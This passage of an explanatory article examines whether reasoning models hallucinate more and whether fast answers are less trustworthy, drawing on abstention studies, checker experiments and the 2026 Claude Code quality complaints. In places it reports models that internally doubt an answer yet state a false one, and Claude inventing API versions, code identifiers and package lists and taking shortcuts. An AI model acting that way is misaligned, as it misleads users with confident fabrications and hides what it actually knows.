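The likely reason is that this training rewards correct answers but not "I don't know", as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues say encourage guessing. The training may also change the working a model writes, so these before-and-after comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of the weights.

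Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of thinking length separately by stopping s1.1's thinking after 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained about as often on one set of mathematics questions and less often on another. DeepSeek's model behaved similarly, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The thinking text often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In these cases the model had done the reasoning it needed and still gave a false answer.

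Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tried to correct this through training. They first compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions and found that, unlike the ordinary versions, the reasoning models were much weaker at abstaining than at answering. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their thinking to identify what was missing, and then kept going. They therefore trained four small reasoning models with a reward that penalizes thinking past that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, thinking became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer ordinary questions.

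These models still thought before answering, so thinking does not by itself stop a model from declining to answer. The training also shortened the thinking, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from shorter thinking and how much from a greater willingness to decline.

The training method also affects accuracy. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Models trained first to imitate worked examples and then on rewards became slightly more accurate. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models trained with only one of these stages mostly got worse. On TriviaQA, MiMo-7B fell from 45.4% to 15.5% after training on rewards alone, and a Llama model with 8 billion weights fell from 63.2% to 47.2% after imitation alone.

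Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, so some of the lost answers may have been abstentions or failures to finish. Their Qwen3-32B row compares a single model with thinking off and on, so the gain from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA is an effect of thinking, not of training.

Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the drop in abstention may be smaller than 24% in models with fuller training. One of the two models behind that figure, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, learned to reason by imitation alone, which is one of the methods that did poorly in their study.

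### The PersonQA figures

Much of the belief that reasoning models hallucinate more goes back to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* from April 2025. It gives results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people based on public facts. Willison (2025) reproduced the table:

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Hallucination rate | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

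The newer o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1. Willison found this interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. All three models in the table think before they answer, so the table can't show that thinking causes hallucinations.

Part of the increase came from answering more often. OpenAI does not say what the rates are percentages of, but if both are shares of all questions, o1 answered about 63% of them and o3 about 92%. The error rate when answering then rises from 25% for o1 to 36% for o3, a real increase but much less than a doubling. For o4-mini it is 57%, but a smaller model that knows less and rarely abstains would have a rate like that whether or not it thinks.

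Later OpenAI models that think did not continue the trend. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made about a third as many false claims as o3 in ChatGPT conversations. In the grid worlds of Liu and colleagues, o3 hallucinated on 6.8% of questions and GPT-5.5 on 5.0%, compared with 12.6% for GPT-4o, an older model that does not think first.

But newer models are not always better at declining to answer when they should. Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated more than Gemini 3.5 Flash on most of the *PhantomBench* questions. When asked what invented terms meant, it hallucinated 41.6% of the time, compared with 37.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models and found no significant association between correct abstention and a model's release date or size.

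### Using a model to catch hallucinations

Companies also use language models to check answers before users see them. The checking model reads a question, some documents and a proposed answer, and decides whether the documents support the answer. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared such checkers with thinking off and on. It also tested models that classify text as safe or unsafe.

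Thinking generally improved the checkers' overall accuracy. But false alarms matter a great deal when most answers are sound. With thinking on, a checker trained to detect hallucinations caught 82.9% of them and wrongly flagged 17.3% of the sound answers. If 50 of every 1,000 answers were hallucinations, this checker would catch about 41 of them and raise about 164 false alarms, so four out of five warnings would be wrong.

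An operator can require more certainty before the checker flags an answer. When Chegini and colleagues set the threshold so that the same checker flagged at most 1% of sound answers, it caught only 35.4% of hallucinations. At that strict setting, checkers usually caught more with thinking off than on. The clearest example is a safety classifier, which caught 40.0% of unsafe texts with thinking off and 13.8% with it on.

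The researchers traced this to how the checker's confidence changes during thinking. They interrupted it after each thinking token and recorded the probability it gave to each verdict. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" climbed from 9% to 99%. The average over many false alarms also rose steadily. By the end, the checker was almost as sure of its mistakes as of its correct verdicts, so no threshold could separate them well. With thinking off, its mistakes tended to have middling probabilities, which a strict threshold filters out.

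There were exceptions, such as the open model QwQ-32B on questions about COVID-19. With thinking on, it made few false alarms and caught 70.6% of hallucinations at the 1% limit, compared with 26.6% when thinking was off. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised this to 79.2%. On the other question sets, the average did about as well as the better mode or improved on it.

Chatbot users don't see these internal probabilities, only the model's stated confidence, and thinking made that a little more accurate at flagging unsafe texts. When QwQ-32B had to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, it caught 15.5% of unsafe texts at the 1% limit with thinking on and 10.0% with thinking off. Both figures are lower than those from its internal probabilities (16.8% with thinking on and 30.6% with it off), and on several sets of texts, using the stated numbers caught no unsafe texts.

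## Whether fast answers are wrong more often than slow ones

Chatbot users can see how long an answer took, but not the model's internal probabilities. The folk advice is to trust fast answers less, which makes sense only if they are wrong more often than slow ones. Experiments that turn thinking on and off can't show whether they are, because the researchers decide which questions the model thinks about. In a chatbot, a router or the model itself often turns thinking on or off depending on the question.

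### How difficulty can reverse the comparison

If a chatbot thinks only about hard questions, its slow answers can be wrong more often than its fast ones, even though thinking makes them more accurate. This can also happen if it sometimes misjudges how hard a question is. As a made-up example, suppose it receives 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, and misjudges one in ten of each kind.

| | Fast answers | Wrong | Slow answers | Wrong |
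|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 900 | 36 (4%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |
| Hard questions | 100 | 60 (60%) | 900 | 360 (40%) |
| All questions | 1,000 | 96 (9.6%) | 1,000 | 362 (36.2%) |

If the questions within each row are equally difficult, thinking halves the error rate on easy questions and cuts it from 60% to 40% on hard ones. Overall, however, slow answers are wrong almost four times as often as fast ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

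A user who knows the question is hard can ignore the row for easy questions. Fast answers to hard questions are wrong 60% of the time and slow ones 40%, so a fast answer is a warning sign.

But the user has to be very sure. If *h* is the chance that the question is hard, judged before the reply arrives, then the chance that a fast answer is wrong is

(0.1*h* × 0.6 + 0.9(1 − *h*) × 0.04) ÷ (0.1*h* + 0.9(1 − *h*))

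When *h* is 90%, this comes to 32%, still below the roughly 40% for a slow answer. The fast answer is riskier only when *h* is above about 94%. A fast reply is evidence that the question is easy, and in this example it outweighs the belief that the question is hard unless that belief is nearly certain.

The threshold depends on how well the chatbot sorts questions by difficulty. If it answered half the questions at each level of difficulty fast, its fast answers would be wrong 32% of the time and its slow ones 21%, and the folk advice would be right.

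"Hard" here also means hard for the model, but users tend to judge difficulty by how hard a question would be for them. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared how long people and models took over the same puzzles. Five thinking models tended to write more on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30, where 1 means both ranked the puzzles identically. A question that looks difficult to a person may therefore get little thinking because it is easy for the model.

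### Thinking length across different questions

Reasoning models think longer about questions they find hard. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues had four open reasoning models answer 90 competition mathematics problems and 198 difficult science questions, 20 times each. For each model, they split the questions into three equal groups by how often the model got them right. On the mathematics problems, R1-32B averaged 5,300 thinking tokens in the easiest group and 15,700 in the hardest.

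Within each of these groups of mathematics problems, wrong answers took more thinking than right ones. But the number of tokens is a poor guide to whether an answer is right unless the problem's difficulty is known. R1-32B's right answers to the hardest problems averaged 14,400 tokens, slightly more than its wrong answers to the easiest ones (13,700).

Answer length predicts errors better in some models than in others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose to a peak of 93% in the third and fourth groups, then fell to 44% in the group with the longest answers. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's longest answers were still 84% correct, only a few points below its best group. A long pause would therefore be a useful warning of an error from DeepSeek-R1, but a very weak one from this Qwen model.

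The early rise for DeepSeek-R1 gives the folk advice some support, since its shortest answers were not its best. *ThinknCheck* (2026) found a similar curve for a small model that checks whether a document supports a claim. When the model's reasoning was very short, it tended to approve too many claims, apparently because the claim and the document shared words, which is close to what people mean by shallow prediction. When its reasoning was very long, it rejected too many. According to the paper, length did not cause these errors, because longer reasoning went with harder cases.

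Other researchers have also found that a middle range of reasoning lengths works best. According to Hassid and colleagues, *When More Is Less* by Yuyang Wu and colleagues showed that the best range depends on the question's difficulty. Zhao and colleagues say that Wu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy with longer reasoning partly to errors that accumulate over many steps.

Researchers commonly measure such a signal by how often it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 50%. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites earlier work in which the length of thinking scored between 62% and 79% for reasoning models. In Althoubi's own tests, output length reached 96.5% on one set of questions. The strongest result came from a model with no reasoning training, so the signal does not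 depend on such training.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out that wrong answers are often longer and that many existing confidence measures implicitly rely on length. They built a score from a model's internal signs of doubt, and it still beat established measures when they controlled for length. A model's internal state therefore contains information about its errors that response time doesn't reveal.

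### Repeated answers to the same question

Comparing a model's answers to the same question controls for difficulty. Hassid and colleagues had each model answer each question 20 times, then compared the shortest answer, the longest and a random one, leaving out attempts that never finished. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Mathematics: shortest | Random | Longest | Science: shortest | Random | Longest |
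|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

For every model, the longest answers were much worse than the shortest. The shortest were usually only a little better than an answer picked at random, so an unusually long answer is stronger evidence of a mistake than a short one is of a correct answer.

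The pattern disappeared on the hardest third of the science questions. There, DeepSeek-R1's right and wrong answers both averaged 17,900 thinking tokens, and the other three models' right answers were slightly longer than their wrong ones. Length was therefore least useful as a warning sign on the hardest questions, where a user would most want one.

Long attempts probably go wrong because the model is stuck. R1-32B used words or phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" an average of 352 times in each wrong answer to the mathematics problems, compared with 95 times in each right answer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that even among answers of similar length, the model more often recalculates the same numbers or contradicts itself in the wrong ones.

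Hassid and colleagues based a method on this pattern. It runs several attempts at once, stops the rest when the first three complete their reasoning, and takes a majority vote among those three. With the same amount of computation, this was more accurate than a vote among all the attempts, and it was up to 33% faster.

None of these answers was immediate, though. The shortest attempts at the mathematics problems averaged between 5,800 and 12,800 thinking tokens, depending on the model, which takes more than a minute at 80 tokens a second. Qwen3-8B solved far fewer competition problems with thinking off than with even 2,000 thinking tokens. For hard mathematics, then, a one-minute answer may be more likely to be correct than an instant or five-minute one. The tests used mathematics and science problems, so they are weak evidence about questions that mainly require recalling facts.

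### When a model thinks too little

A model that decides how much to think can misjudge a task, as the hypothetical chatbot did when it answered a tenth of its hard questions fast. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may have run into this in early 2026. Nolan reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking in February, and that many developers then complained that Claude was making more mistakes and taking inappropriate shortcuts.

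The most specific account is a Hacker News comment by Boris Cherny (bcherny), who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had read five transcripts from one user, all with the effort level set to "high". Claude had generated no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The invented details included a version number for a payment service's API, part of the identifier for a saved version of the code, and a list of software packages. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be allocating too little reasoning to certain turns and that Anthropic was investigating.

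This matches the folk claim, even within the same sessions at the same setting. But the user sent in these transcripts because something had gone wrong. Cherny did not report how many other turns without reasoning were correct, so we can't calculate an error rate for fast answers.

It is also unclear whether more thinking would have fixed the problem. Cherny suggested switching off adaptive thinking, which gives the model a fixed thinking budget. One user replied that this made a huge difference, while another still got poor results. Thinking alone can't produce an identifier that the model has never seen. If more thinking helped, it may have been by prompting Claude to look up the detail in the user's files.

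Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three other changes, two of which affected thinking, and doesn't mention these invented details. In March, Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results and much shorter waits at medium. Users noticed the decline, and about a month later Anthropic reversed the change, calling it "the wrong tradeoff".

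The other was a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. After the idle period, the software deleted Claude's earlier thinking at every turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its choices and became forgetful and repetitive. A user could not have detected this by timing the replies, because the missing thinking belonged to earlier turns.

Users also had trouble telling whether thinking had decreased. One widely shared analysis linked the mistakes to shallower thinking. According to Nolan, Cherny replied that some of its data had probably been misread because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning.

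### Fast answers and short answers

Short answers and fast answers are different, though people sometimes treat them as the same. A model can think for a minute and reply with one name, or start immediately and write a page. Asking for a short reply carries its own risk.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) describes tests in which the company Giskard gave models either neutral instructions or instructions to be concise, such as "answer this question briefly". Most models became less resistant to hallucination when told to be concise, with a drop of 20% in the worst cases. PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 64%. If the score is the share of questions the model handled properly, its failures more than doubled, from 16% to 36%.

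Giskard's explanation is that correcting a user takes more words than agreeing. In one of its examples, the question refers to a nonexistent agreement between France and Italy. A model can go along with the premise in a sentence but needs more room to explain that there was no such agreement. The explanation applies less to the question about the chemist, because "I don't know" is as short as the name of a university.

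These tests date from April 2025. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), Giskard's later update, added reasoning models and found them better than other models at debunking false claims that a user states openly, but no better when a false premise was hidden in the question. The update compares different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, and it doesn't report a new test of brevity.

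Brevity can also hurt a model that can think. The last of the three changes that Anthropic blamed was an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25 words. One of Anthropic's evaluations showed a 3% drop in coding quality, not factual accuracy, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

Limiting the length of an answer sometimes improves accuracy. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) looked at problems on which large models had done much worse than small ones (40% correct against 84%). Telling the large models to be brief raised their accuracy by 26 points, but these were problems the large models had done badly on, so the gain doesn't carry over to questions in general. Accuracy fell for both large and small models when they had to give only the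 answer. Asking for brevity can remove rambling, but with thinking off it can also leave the model nowhere to write out its steps.

### Checks that work better than speed

A user who doubts a fast answer can ask again with thinking on. If the two answers differ, the second deserves more trust, but not always much more. When the University of Maryland tested Qwen3-8B on trivia with and without thinking, exactly one of the two answers was right on about 19% of the questions, and in 61% of those cases it was the one with thinking. The advantage is probably larger for multi-hop questions, since thinking helped much more on FRAMES than on trivia.

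Telling a model to answer only when sure can reduce wrong answers without taking extra time. When Zhao and colleagues reran some of their SimpleQA tests without that instruction, Qwen3-8B got more than 90% of the questions wrong, compared with 30% when it had the instruction and thought for its usual length. Gemini 2.5 Flash got more than 70% wrong, compared with 48% with the instruction and its smallest thinking budget. However, the instruction leads some models, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, to decline most questions, probably including some they could have answered correctly.

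Another check is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Zhao and colleagues collected up to 15 answers per question from each of five models and used the majority vote. The share of wrong answers fell for all five, including by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy hardly changed, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained about 4 points on SimpleQA.

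As with longer thinking, most of the improvement came from abstention. On SimpleQA, when the vote removed one of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, it replaced it with an abstention 74% of the time and a right answer 26% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the replacement was an abstention 97% of the time. A model that usually declines a question may still guess occasionally, so a user who asks once might get a guess when a vote would return "I don't know".

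Voting exposes errors only if the wrong answers differ, and Althoubi found that thinking makes them more alike. He ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking off and on, collecting eight answers to each of 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems. For each problem, he calculated the chance that two wrong answers match. If three of a model's five wrong answers are the same, 3 of the 10 possible pairs match, or 30%.

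With thinking on, this chance rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two models and five sets of problems. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 30% to 49% on MATH-500 and from 59% to 77% on a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. The rise remained when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. So when a model is wrong after thinking, asking again is less likely to reveal the error.

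Thinking also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on MATH-500 voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement with or without thinking. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

A model's answers can mostly agree and still be wrong. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which, when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to difficult science questions agreed, the model was still wrong 48% of the time. The figure is approximate because the data came from students' coursework, with no record of the exact model versions.

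A user could ask the question about the chemist in several new conversations. If the replies name different universities for the same one of the adviser's degrees, at most one university is correct, and the user has reason to be careful. If they all name the same university, the model may be repeating a single mistake, since every reply comes from the same weights. A search for the adviser's name can provide evidence from outside the model, provided the user or the model reads the results.
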